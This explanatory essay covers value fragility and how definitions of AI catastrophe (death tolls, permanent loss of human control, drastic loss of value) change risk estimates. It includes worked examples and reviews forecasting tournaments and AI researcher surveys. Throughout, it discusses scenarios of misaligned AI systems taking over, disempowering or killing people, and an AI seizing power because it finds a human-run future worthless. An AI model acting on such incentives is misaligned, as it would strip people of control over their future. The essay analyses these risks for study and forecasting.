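# Definitions of AI catastrophe and when value fragility changes a risk estimate

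## What value fragility claims and what a risk estimate counts

Value fragility is the claim that a future intensely optimised for one set of values will be worth little when judged by a slightly different set. Writers on AI risk use it to explain why a powerful AI system with almost the right goals could still bring about a disaster. Many of them, along with forecasters and survey respondents, also estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom). Whether someone who comes to believe in value fragility should raise their estimate depends on what they count as a catastrophe, because people use the word for human extinction, for a permanent loss of human control, and for a future that falls far short of what it could have been.

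### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gave the idea its name. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, held that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. The system must also inherit what he called metamorals, roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.

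Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all of human value, but no dislike of repetition, would find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time, across all the space it could reach. The experience might be wonderful, but most people would not want a universe of identical copies. He gave two more examples. One mind cares about the feeling of discovery or love but not about whether anything real lies behind it, so it becomes its own experience machine. Another makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he admitted that he did not know whether such a mind is possible.

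Yudkowsky thought that intelligence alone would not make a mind get bored as humans do. He expected most agents that maximise some quantity to explore only while exploring helped them do so, then repeat the best option they had found. He considered the human taste for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution. He had no objection to a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he thought it would come about only if something with values that favour such a future worked to produce it.

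People tend to forget that the claim is limited: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". Yudkowsky argued that there is more than one omission that would be enough on its own. He left out most of the defence, saying that it rested on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, so the essay relies heavily on its examples. Each example removes a whole dimension of value, which is a rather special kind of small error.

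### Carlsmith's version

Joe Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) states the claim without mentioning human values. If two agents, A and B, have slightly different values, then by default we should expect a future optimised very intensely for A's values to be quite low in value by B's. Carlsmith first stated this for "values on reflection", the consistent values an agent would endorse after some idealised process of thinking them through. He then offered a simpler version for any two value systems, whether or not anyone has reflected on them.

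The value fragility claim applies in both directions if "slightly different" does. An AI system with near-miss values (values that closely but not exactly resemble human ones) might build a future that people find worthless, and it might find the future that people would build equally worthless. Carlsmith was mainly interested in how the second possibility could affect an AI system's incentives. The claim can also apply to two humans whose values differ slightly.

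Carlsmith's earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, reconstructs the argument for value fragility from extremal Goodhart, a variant of the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once someone targets it. In this argument, the true values and the slightly wrong values agree fairly well over the limited range of situations anyone has met so far, but an extreme optimiser searches a vastly larger range. Somewhere in that range the agreement breaks down, and beyond that point the highest possible score on the wrong values is no evidence of a world's true worth. You should then expect a world with that score to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing.

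Carlsmith did not think this was airtight, since it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down. It also has the odd consequence that value is not fragile for someone whose main concern is that there be no suffering, since that person might be quite content with a random arrangement of matter.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the gap mathematically. It models an AI system that must pass a test before its developers let it optimise the world. Let f(x) be the value people assign to a state of the world x, and g(x) the value the AI assigns, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Passing the test guarantees that, over some sample of states, f and g differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that however small α and β are, some g passes the test and still drives human value to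 its minimum as optimising power grows without limit. They construct g by adding a very thin spike to f at the state people like least, high enough to make it the state the AI values most. The test hardly ever samples the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will still bring about that state.

This proves that such a g exists, not that training would produce one, and Cross and colleagues call the construction not particularly natural. In their second result, the AI cares about everything people care about but may trade those things off at a different rate. For example, a restaurant agent that values both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The theorem places no bound on how far the AI's rate of exchange may differ from the human one, so it covers some large errors as well as small ones.

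Compare a stricter kind of closeness. Suppose g never differs from f by more than ε in any state whatsoever. Then the state the AI likes best is worth at least the human optimum minus 2ε: the AI may overrate its own favourite by ε and underrate the human favourite by ε, and that is all the room it has. In symbols, with x_g the AI's favourite state and x_f the human one,

f(x_g) ≥ g(x_g) − ε ≥ g(x_f) − ε ≥ f(x_f) − 2ε.

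In the companion post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross accepts that a condition of this sort rules out the worst cases as ε shrinks, but doubts that anyone could guarantee it across every state. Whether "slightly" wrong values are safe to optimise therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. Values that are a little off everywhere are safe, at least in this model, but values that are exactly right in nearly every state and badly wrong in a few unvisited ones may not be.

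### Two claims that often travel with it

People who talk about value fragility often also think that different people or systems would end up with different values even after long reflection. Carlsmith treats this as a separate claim, and each can be true without the other. People with a wide range of temperaments might settle on the same values after enough thought, while any AI system that missed those values by a little would still build something worthless. Or people might never fully agree, but each would find the others' ideal futures pretty good.

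The claims that reflection leaves people with different values and that value is fragile are much more worrying together than apart, because together they imply that almost anyone else's ideal future would look poor to you. Carlsmith imagines a group of classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure as possible, disagreeing slightly about what the best pleasure is. If differences this small matter that much, each would see the others' ideal universes much as most people see a universe full of paperclips. Some of the minds in Yudkowsky's examples are also not very alien, since Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith guessed that small variations on a single person would often converge, and said he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great.

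The other claim is a prediction that powerful agents will in fact optimise the future intensely. This needs a further argument, because fragility is only the conditional claim that if something optimises the future intensely for nearly right values, the result is poor. In the usual picture, an AI system maximises a single quantity, always has a use for more resources and cares about the whole future without limit. Carlsmith regards each of these as a substantive assumption. A system might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a tiny share of the available resources, or care mostly about the task in front of it. Researchers have also looked for designs that limit how hard a system optimises, such as the quantiliser, which picks an action from some top fraction of the options instead of the very best one. If such designs work and developers use them, fragility could be true in theory but matter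 rather little in practice.

### Why people dispute it

The stock example of value fragility, an AI system that turns the universe into paperclips, isn't a good test of the claim because the system's values are nowhere near human ones. Even a system that optimised only weakly for paperclips would produce almost nothing that people care about, so the example makes value look fragile without testing values that are nearly right. Carlsmith suggests thinking instead about an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. Over a restricted range of options, such a system might behave much as its developers hoped. Its choices may diverge from theirs only under very hard optimisation. Carlsmith leaves open how hard the optimisation must be, though he thinks some extremity is probably necessary when the values are close.

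Another possible way to avoid the problem is for one agent to care, even a little, about how well things go by the other's values. An AI system with some regard for human values could leave room for them while pursuing its own, particularly if its own were easy to satisfy.

The effect of leaving out one part of value also depends on how the parts combine. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example in which a limited budget is spent on two goods, happiness and beauty, and a world's total value is the sum of the two. The best affordable world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only happiness produces about 4.25 of it and no beauty, which is around 64 per cent of the best total. This is an improvement if the world started with 2 of each, but a loss if it started with 3 of each.

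Suppose instead that value is the product of happiness and beauty. The same optimiser, making the same choice, now produces a world worth zero. Yudkowsky's boredom case resembles the product, because without variety the rest counts for little. How fragile human value is depends partly on how much of it behaves like a product and how much like a sum, and inventing more examples of missing ingredients won't settle that. On the evidence so far, fragility is a serious possibility under intense optimisation and much less likely otherwise.

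### What a probability of catastrophe counts

A probability of catastrophe is always the probability of a particular event, even when the person giving it has not said which, and the wording alone is a poor guide. In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper *AI Survival Stories*, Svarc notes that the paper seems to use "existential risk" and "AI systems destroy humanity" interchangeably. The paper counts drastic reductions in the human population as well as extinction, over a period of a few thousand years. A reader who took "destroy humanity" to mean extinction this century would be thinking of a different event. Cross and colleagues move even further from the everyday sense by defining a "catastrophic" outcome as one in which human value ends up at its minimum, without mentioning deaths.

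Most estimates count one of four things:

- Deaths: on a death-toll definition, a catastrophe is a stated number or share of human deaths, with extinction as the limit.
- Control: on a loss-of-control definition, a catastrophe is humanity's permanent loss of power over its future, whether or not people survive.
- Drastic loss: on a drastic-loss definition, which philosophers have tried to make precise, a catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the value or potential of humanity's future.
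- Fraction of value lost: this measure scores each future from 0 (as good as extinction) to 1 (a best feasible future), with futures worse than extinction below 0, and reports the expected shortfall from 1.

The fraction of value lost is an average over futures, not the probability of an event, although people can quote either as a percentage.

Suppose AI systems take over the world but don't kill anyone, perhaps because they care slightly about people or because killing them isn't worth the trouble. People live in reasonable comfort but never regain any say over what happens. The AI systems use all the other resources they can reach to pursue near-miss values, such as one excellent experience repeated endlessly, and the future as a whole is worth almost nothing by the survivors' own standards.

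This outcome is a catastrophe under a loss-of-control definition but not under a death-toll definition. Under the loss-of-control definition, it would be a catastrophe even if the AI systems had built something marvellous. It is also a catastrophe under a drastic-loss definition, but only because the future turned out to be worth so little that the fraction of value lost is close to 1.

The same beliefs can give different headline estimates (the single numbers by which people usually quote a survey, a forecast or somebody's view), depending on the question. Suppose someone gives a 5 per cent chance to AI systems killing everyone, 15 per cent to the outcome just described, and 80 per cent to a future that people control and that goes about as well as it could. Asked for the chance of extinction, this person should answer 5 per cent. Asked for the chance of loss of control or drastic loss,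 they should answer 20 per cent. Their expected fraction of value lost is also about 0.2.

A second person might accept the same probabilities for who survives and who is in control, but disagree that the surviving world would be worthless. They might doubt that near-miss values would lead to such a bad outcome. Or they might care mainly about whether people now alive and their descendants live decently, and not much about distant galaxies. They would give the same probabilities for extinction and loss of control, but a lower one for drastic loss.

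## How to test whether fragility changes an estimate

Breaking an estimate into its parts shows whether a disagreement about the worth of the surviving world can affect it and, if so, through which part.

### The estimate as a sum

Call each way the future could go an outcome, s. An estimate of catastrophe needs two numbers for every outcome: its probability, P(s), and how far it counts as a catastrophe, c(s). The estimate is the sum over all outcomes:

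estimate = Σ P(s) × c(s)

On a yes-or-no definition, c(s) is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of catastrophe. If the definition measures the fraction of value lost, c(s) is 1 − v(s), where v(s) is the outcome's value on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. An outcome worth 0.3 therefore adds 70 per cent of its probability to the estimate. An outcome worse than extinction has a negative v(s), so it adds more than its probability.

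*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines the value of a future using gambles that risk extinction. A future is worth 0.3 to you if you would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of near-term extinction. Low scores are therefore harder to accept than they look. If you score a comfortable but flawed world at 0.05, you should be willing to swap it for a 6 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 94 per cent chance of near-term extinction.

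Someone who comes to believe in value fragility lowers v(s) for the outcomes in which something optimises hard for near-miss values. That can change their estimate directly, by changing which outcomes count as catastrophes or how much they count, and indirectly, by changing how likely the outcomes are. Writing c′ and P′ for the numbers after the change of mind:

direct effect = Σ P(s) × [c′(s) − c(s)]

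indirect effect = Σ [P′(s) − P(s)] × c′(s)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the whole change in the estimate. A direct effect is possible only if c depends on v, so there is none under a definition that mentions only deaths or only control. An indirect effect is possible under any definition. For example, an AI system may be more inclined to seize power because it expects to find a human-run future worthless.

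### The steps

Holding the probabilities fixed isolates the direct effect. The test then goes as follows:

1. Write out the event. Say what has to happen, by when, and whether AI systems have to cause it. If the event is a loss of value, say how large the loss must be and what you are comparing it with.
2. List the outcomes and give each a probability. Describe them by who survives, who rules and what the rulers value, leaving out how good the result is.
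3. Mark the outcomes in which people survive and whoever is in charge has near-miss values.
4. Lower v for the marked outcomes and leave everything else alone.
5. Work out c again for each outcome, add up, and see whether the total has moved.

Writing out the event takes care even when the event is death. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a rough estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized power. It counts people as dead if an AI system changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different. If an AI system left every body alive but rewired every brain to approve of it, humanity would be extinct under this definition. The definition still does not refer to the worth of the future as a whole, so c does not depend on v. But a reader who saw only the word "extinction" would leave out a kind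 of outcome that the estimate includes.

If the descriptions of outcomes include value, your judgments of value can affect the probabilities. Suppose one of your outcomes is "people rule and the future turns out well". If you come to believe in fragility, you will think fewer sets of values lead to a good future, so you will give that outcome a lower probability. You have changed your opinion of the results but not of what anyone will do, so this isn't an indirect effect, even though it looks like one. "People rule and act on the right values" avoids the problem, because you can keep its probability fixed while you change your mind about everyone else's values.

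### A worked example

These numbers are invented. Human rule is "flawed" if the people in charge hold near-miss values, and people rule "well" if they act on the right values.

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 5% | 0 |
| AI rules with alien values, people survive | 5% | 0 |
| AI rules with near-miss values, people survive | 10% | f |
| People rule with flawed values | 30% | g |
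| People rule well | 50% | 0.9 |

Only f and g depend on how fragile value is. In the fragile case, f is 0.01 and g is 0.05. In the middle case they are 0.3 and 0.6, and in the robust case they are 0.6 and 0.8. The example assumes in all three cases that people with flawed values would do somewhat better than AI systems with near-miss values.

A toy model by Moorhouse and MacAskill gives values of g near 0.05, which may seem absurdly low for a world run by people. They treat the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averaging 0.5, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, so the average future is about 6 or 7 per cent as good as one of the best. The result depends on value behaving like a product, and whether it does is a large part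 of what people disagree about.

Here are the estimates for each case:

| What the estimate counts | Fragile | Middle | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss of more than 90% of value | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Loss of more than half of value | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected fraction of value lost | 53% | 34% | 25% |

The extinction estimate includes only the outcome in which everyone dies. Neither f nor g appears in it, so it stays at 5 per cent.

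The estimate for loss of control adds the two outcomes in which AI systems rule over survivors, for a total of 20 per cent. In the robust case, the AI systems with near-miss values build a world worth 0.6, which is much better than extinction, but people have still lost control. Believing in fragility would make you think loss of control is worse, but your estimate of its probability would still be 20 per cent.

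An outcome counts as a loss of more than 90 per cent if its value is below 0.1. Extinction and rule by AI systems with alien values always count, and together they have a probability of 10 per cent. In the fragile case, f and g are also below 0.1, which adds 40 percentage points and brings the estimate to 50 per cent. In the middle case f is 0.3 and g is 0.6, and in the robust case they are 0.6 and 0.8. All four values are above 0.1, so the estimate is 10 per cent in both cases. Someone who halved the value they assign to a near-miss AI future, from 0.6 to 0.3, would therefore report the same estimate.

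With the threshold at half, the middle and robust cases give different estimates, because f falls from 0.6 to 0.3, crossing 0.5. The fall in g from 0.8 to 0.6 still doesn't change the estimate, because g stays above 0.5. Yet the fall in g lowers expected value by 6 points, compared with 3 for the fall in f, because flawed human rule is three times as likely.

A halfway threshold can also exaggerate the effect of a small change in f. If f fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the probability of losing more than half would rise by 10 points, while the expected fraction lost would rise by only 0.2 points. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who use the halfway mark to define a "mostly-great" future, say there is "nothing magical" about it. On their scale, going from 10 to 20 per cent of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 45 to 55 per cent.

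Both thresholds have some support, though the choice is open to dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, the philosopher Greaves (2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a "large fraction" of the value of humanity's future. She suggests 90 per cent for that fraction but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

The expected fraction lost has no threshold, so it changes whenever f or g does. A 0.1 drop in f adds 1 point, and a 0.1 drop in g adds 3. Even the outcome in which people rule well always adds 5 points, because it is worth 0.9 rather than 1.

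### Whose near-miss values count

The expected fraction lost is about 28 percentage points higher in the fragile case than in the robust case, and flawed human rule accounts for more than 22 of those points. Fragility therefore matters in this example mostly because of what it implies about the people in charge, although people usually raise it out of concern about an AI system's values. Whether the loss from flawed human rule belongs in an estimate of AI catastrophe depends on the event you wrote out in the first step.

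If the estimate counts only losses that follow from AI systems taking over or killing everyone, it excludes losses from flawed human rule. The probability of losing more than half is then 20 per cent in the fragile and middle cases and 10 per cent in the robust case. The expected fraction lost through AI is about 20 per cent in the fragile case, 17 per cent in the middle case and 14 per cent in the robust case. Fragility still affects the estimate directly, but much less.

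It's not always clear which losses to exclude, though. If a government used advanced AI to permanently impose its slightly wrong values on everyone, some people would call that an AI catastrophe and others an ordinary political one. If estimates leave this open, two based on the same beliefs could differ by 30 points, at least in the fragile case.

### Stricter cut-offs and other baselines

A cut-off for catastrophe can be so strict that the estimate stays the same even if value is fragile. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. A future counts as a near-total loss only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. According to the paper, a cut-off at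 exactly zero would be less useful, partly because on many views a takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth nothing at all.

We can apply this to the example, leaving aside the time limit. In the fragile case f is 0.01, or one percentage point, which is ten times the maximum for a near-total loss. The probability of near-total loss is therefore 10 per cent in all three cases, and Surviving is 90 per cent. Fragility changes only Flourishing, which is about 52 per cent in the fragile case, 73 in the middle case and 83 in the robust one.

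Some people expect surviving futures to be worse than in the fragile case. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill says his own view is close to one on which the chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but a surviving future is less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. On those numbers, the probability of near-total loss is below 20 per cent, while the expected fraction of value lost is above 90 per cent.

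The estimate depends on the baseline as well as the cut-off. The table measures losses against a best feasible future, but Greaves also discusses definitions that measure them against the future's previously expected value. The lower that expectation, the worse an outcome has to be to count as losing most of it. In the fragile case the expectation is only about 0.47, so an outcome has to fall below about 0.047 to lose 90 per cent of it. Flawed human rule, at 0.05, is just above that threshold and no longer counts as a catastrophe. The estimate therefore drops from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, although no one's beliefs about the world have changed.

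### If you aren't sure how fragile value is

Most people won't be confident which of these cases they are in. If you think the fragile and robust cases are equally likely, the natural shortcut is to average the values, which gives an f of about 0.31 and a g of about 0.43, and then apply the definition. Both averages are between 0.1 and 0.5, so you would report a 50 per cent chance of losing more than half and a 10 per cent chance of losing more than 90 per cent.

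Both answers are wrong because they average the cases before applying the threshold, which means judging whether a mediocre future that you don't expect would be a catastrophe. The correct method is to work out the estimate separately for each case and then average the results, which gives 30 per cent for either threshold. The order doesn't matter for the expected fraction lost, which is about 39 per cent either way.

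Even a modest credence in fragility can change the estimate considerably. If you start from the robust case and give the fragile one a 10 per cent chance, your probability of losing more than half rises from 10 to 14 per cent.

### When the definitions agree

As long as no outcome is worse than extinction, the direct effect can't be larger than the total probability of the outcomes you marked in the third step. In the example this limit is 40 points, and both drastic-loss estimates change by the full 40 points between the robust and fragile cases. If survival under near-miss values has zero probability, the limit is zero, and fragility has no direct effect under any of the definitions.

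Someone who expects every AI takeover to kill everyone is in this position, at least as far as AI systems are concerned. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to this view. It says it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", because an AI system would probably consume the Earth for resources, but it doesn't claim certainty. Value fragility can therefore have little direct effect on Yudkowsky's own estimate of AI catastrophe.

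If we move all 20 percentage points of AI rule and extinction into "everyone dies", and assume that people otherwise rule well, then extinction, loss of control and both kinds of drastic loss each have a probability of 20 per cent, however fragile value is. The expected fraction lost is 28 per cent, because good human rule is still worth only 0.9, and fragility doesn't change that figure either.

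Restoring the 30 per cent chance that people rule with flawed values makes the probability of losing more than half 50 per cent in the fragile case and 20 per cent in the other two. So even if we expect every takeover to be fatal, fragility can still change an estimate that also covers the mistakes people might make while in charge.

Redwood Research's guesses allow for far more survivors. Its notes estimate that if misaligned AI systems took over, the chance of human extinction would be around 25 per cent and the expected share of people killed would be around half. The main reason is that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough for them to do it. The notes describe this as very speculative.

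With a 20 per cent chance of takeover, those guesses imply a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 15 per cent chance that people survive under AI rule, the same split as in the example. According to the notes, the future would probably be much less good if people survived under AI rule. Whether that would be a drastic loss depends on how much less good it would be. For the part of that 15 per cent in which the AI systems have near-miss values, the answer could depend on whether value is fragile.

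All of this assumes that a world without people is worth nothing, whatever replaces them. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, though, the end of the human population counts as extinction, with a value of 0, only if no morally valuable successor takes its place. Greaves points out that even a takeover by AI systems with no feelings, followed by human extinction, might not be an existential catastrophe if those systems create large numbers of beings with good lives. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should split "everyone dies" according to what the AI systems value, and mark the near-miss part as well.

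## Surveys and forecasting questions that count deaths, extinction or loss of control

Most quoted estimates of AI catastrophe risk come from forecasting projects or surveys of AI researchers. Forecasting projects tend to ask about deaths and specify how many would count as a catastrophe. The best-known surveys combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, which makes it harder to tell whether value fragility should affect the answer.

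### Forecasts with a death toll

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in a particular danger such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The participants made forecasts on their own, then argued in teams and revised them.

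Under the tournament's definitions, a catastrophe was the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, and extinction was a fall to below 5,000 people. The median AI expert gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at about 2.1 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

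*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in its strict biological sense, meaning that no member of the species is left alive. Humanity would not yet be extinct even if the survivors could no longer reproduce. If 4,000 people survived, humanity would count as extinct under the tournament's definition but not under this paper's. The difference probably has little effect on anyone's estimate, since few disasters that kill nearly everyone would leave between one and a few thousand survivors.

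The gap between extinction and collapse matters much more. People live far apart, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would cause extinction only if it also had some way of killing all the survivors. This may be one reason the AI experts' median estimate was four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction.

The answer to either of the tournament's questions depends on how many people die, when, and whether AI was the cause. Value fragility does not directly affect the answer, as with any death-toll definition.

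Participants answered the same precisely defined question but had very different views about what AI would do. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts for extinction by AI ran from roughly one in a million to 37 per cent.

Metaculus, a website where forecasters build a public track record, splits the same kind of event into a chain of questions. The first is whether the world's population will fall by at least 10 per cent in any period of five years or less before 2100. Others are whether AI would be the main cause of such a catastrophe, and whether a catastrophe caused by AI would cut the population by 95 per cent or more. Multiplying the answers gives a probability of near-extinction through AI. For example, invented answers of 20, 30 and 40 per cent give 2.4 per cent. Metaculus has a separate question about human extinction before 2100 from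 any cause. All of these questions concern the number of people alive, so fragility has no direct effect on them either.

The most recent forecasts of this kind come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whom the institute surveys regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round of questions from May and June 2026. The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe so deadly that, five years on, more than a tenth of the people who were living when the period began are dead. Forecasters answered separately for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and one in which it is rapid, so that AI matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

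| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The probabilities in each column are conditional on one scenario. To get an overall probability of catastrophe, you would have to weight the scenarios, including anything between them, by how likely you think they are. Quoting the 10 per cent alone leaves out the condition that progress is rapid.

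The two questions also measure the 10 per cent threshold differently. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, out of a population of just over 8 billion, so nearly 4 per cent of those alive at the start of a five-year period would die anyway. Read literally, the institute's 2026 wording includes these deaths, so a catastrophe would need to add only a little over 6 per cent. Metaculus instead counts the fall in population, and in an ordinary five years births exceed deaths by about 4 per cent of the population. A catastrophe spread over five years would therefore have to kill around 14 per cent if births continued as normal, while a sudden one would need to kill only slightly more than 10 per cent. Forecasters probably ignore these differences and think of a tenth of humanity.

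### Lower thresholds and looser headlines

Some projects use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause such an outcome by 2030.

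A million deaths is about 0.012 per cent of the world's population, so this threshold is some 800 times lower than the tournament's. An event that killed nobody could also qualify if it was expensive enough. Deciding how much damage to democracy is "civilisation-scale" takes some judgement about institutions in 2030, but it doesn't require an opinion on what a future optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth.

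The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Value fragility does not directly affect these estimates, which are far higher than the same panel's estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

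Headlines often fail to distinguish between these thresholds. A Bloomberg article reprinted in Greek by Insider.gr says that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high, and it cites the institute's forecasts as the best available attempt to estimate the risk. But a catastrophe that just meets the institute's threshold would leave about nine in ten people alive. If the tournament's four-to-one ratio between catastrophe and extinction still holds, the 10 per cent forecast for 2100 under rapid progress would correspond to an extinction forecast of about 2.5 per cent.

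### Why forecasters count deaths

The main argument for counting deaths is that people can observe them. If AI systems took over and left everyone alive, historians could disagree for a long time about whether the result was a tragedy. It would be much easier to establish whether a tenth of humanity had died.

We can also check forecasts of observable events. In 2031 it will be clear whether more than a tenth of the people alive in 2026 have died, so we can score anyone who gave a probability for that period. Nobody could score a forecast about lost potential this way, because the loss might take millions of years to unfold and people might still disagree about its size.

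Scoring works less well for the events that matter most. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, and someone who forecasts for 2100 will probably not live to see the result. The tournament's organisers tried to address this partly by rewarding participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. That gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it tests how well they understand other forecasters, who can all be wrong. Questions with lower thresholds help somewhat, because they will resolve sooner and more often. In the 2026 round, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller harm event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031.

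Forecasters also have to decide whether AI was the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of each expert's total catastrophe risk that came from AI. The median share was about two thirds if progress is rapid and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Some forecasters with high shares said that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought that the routes without AI were still substantial risks. Two people could therefore expect the same pandemic, with the same death toll, and disagree about whether it was an AI catastrophe.

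Another advantage of counting deaths is that people in the field can share an estimate even though they disagree about what makes a future good. Someone who thinks one perfect experience repeated forever would be wonderful and someone who thinks it would be worthless can both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. They can also both revise that number in response to the same evidence about AI systems.

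The decision to count only deaths favors some ethical views over others, even though the estimate itself does not. Someone who thinks AI rule over survivors would be about as bad as extinction could reasonably ask for a second estimate that includes that outcome, but could not reasonably add its risk to the first estimate and still call the total the risk of extinction.

### Five boxes and "extremely bad"

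The most quoted surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first edition, which 352 researchers answered, 21 per cent of those contacted. The 2022 edition had 738 respondents. Both editions surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts included researchers from six publication venues and got 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those it contacted.

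One question appeared in much the same form in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divide 100 per cent probability between five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in all three surveys.

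This is a question about value, with extinction as an example. Fragility can therefore affect the answer directly, depending on what the respondent compares the outcome with. Suppose AI systems with near-miss values rule the world and the surviving humans live comfortably. That might be "on balance good" compared with life today, but almost a total loss compared with everything humanity could have achieved. AI Impacts didn't specify the comparison, and the phrase "on humanity" may lead people to think about human lives rather than the rest of the universe. Fragility makes a difference only for respondents who make the second comparison.

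The option also has no threshold. A respondent who thinks a near-miss future would be worth 0.3 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future has to decide whether that is extremely bad or just bad, and readers of the results can't tell which they chose.

### Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

AI Impacts' other question is more direct: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", followed by "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 about half of the respondents received this version. A quarter received one about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same outcome, and the last quarter received the general version with a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future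 of AI*, report these results:

| Cause and time limit in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The 2022 results were similar, though only 149 people answered the general version and 162 answered the one about control. The medians were also 5 and 10 per cent, and the means were 15.7 and 20.5 per cent.

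AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each version has few answers because AI Impacts split the respondents among three versions. Some readers have thought that most respondents skipped the subject, but nearly everyone answered one of the three versions, and nearly everyone also answered the question with five options.

People who already fear AI may also have been keener to take part, but there is fairly good evidence that they don't account for the median. The invitation didn't mention risk, and only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about that impact, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. This doesn't show that the researchers are good at forecasting, and Grace and colleagues say there are signs that they aren't.

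### The edition of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled.

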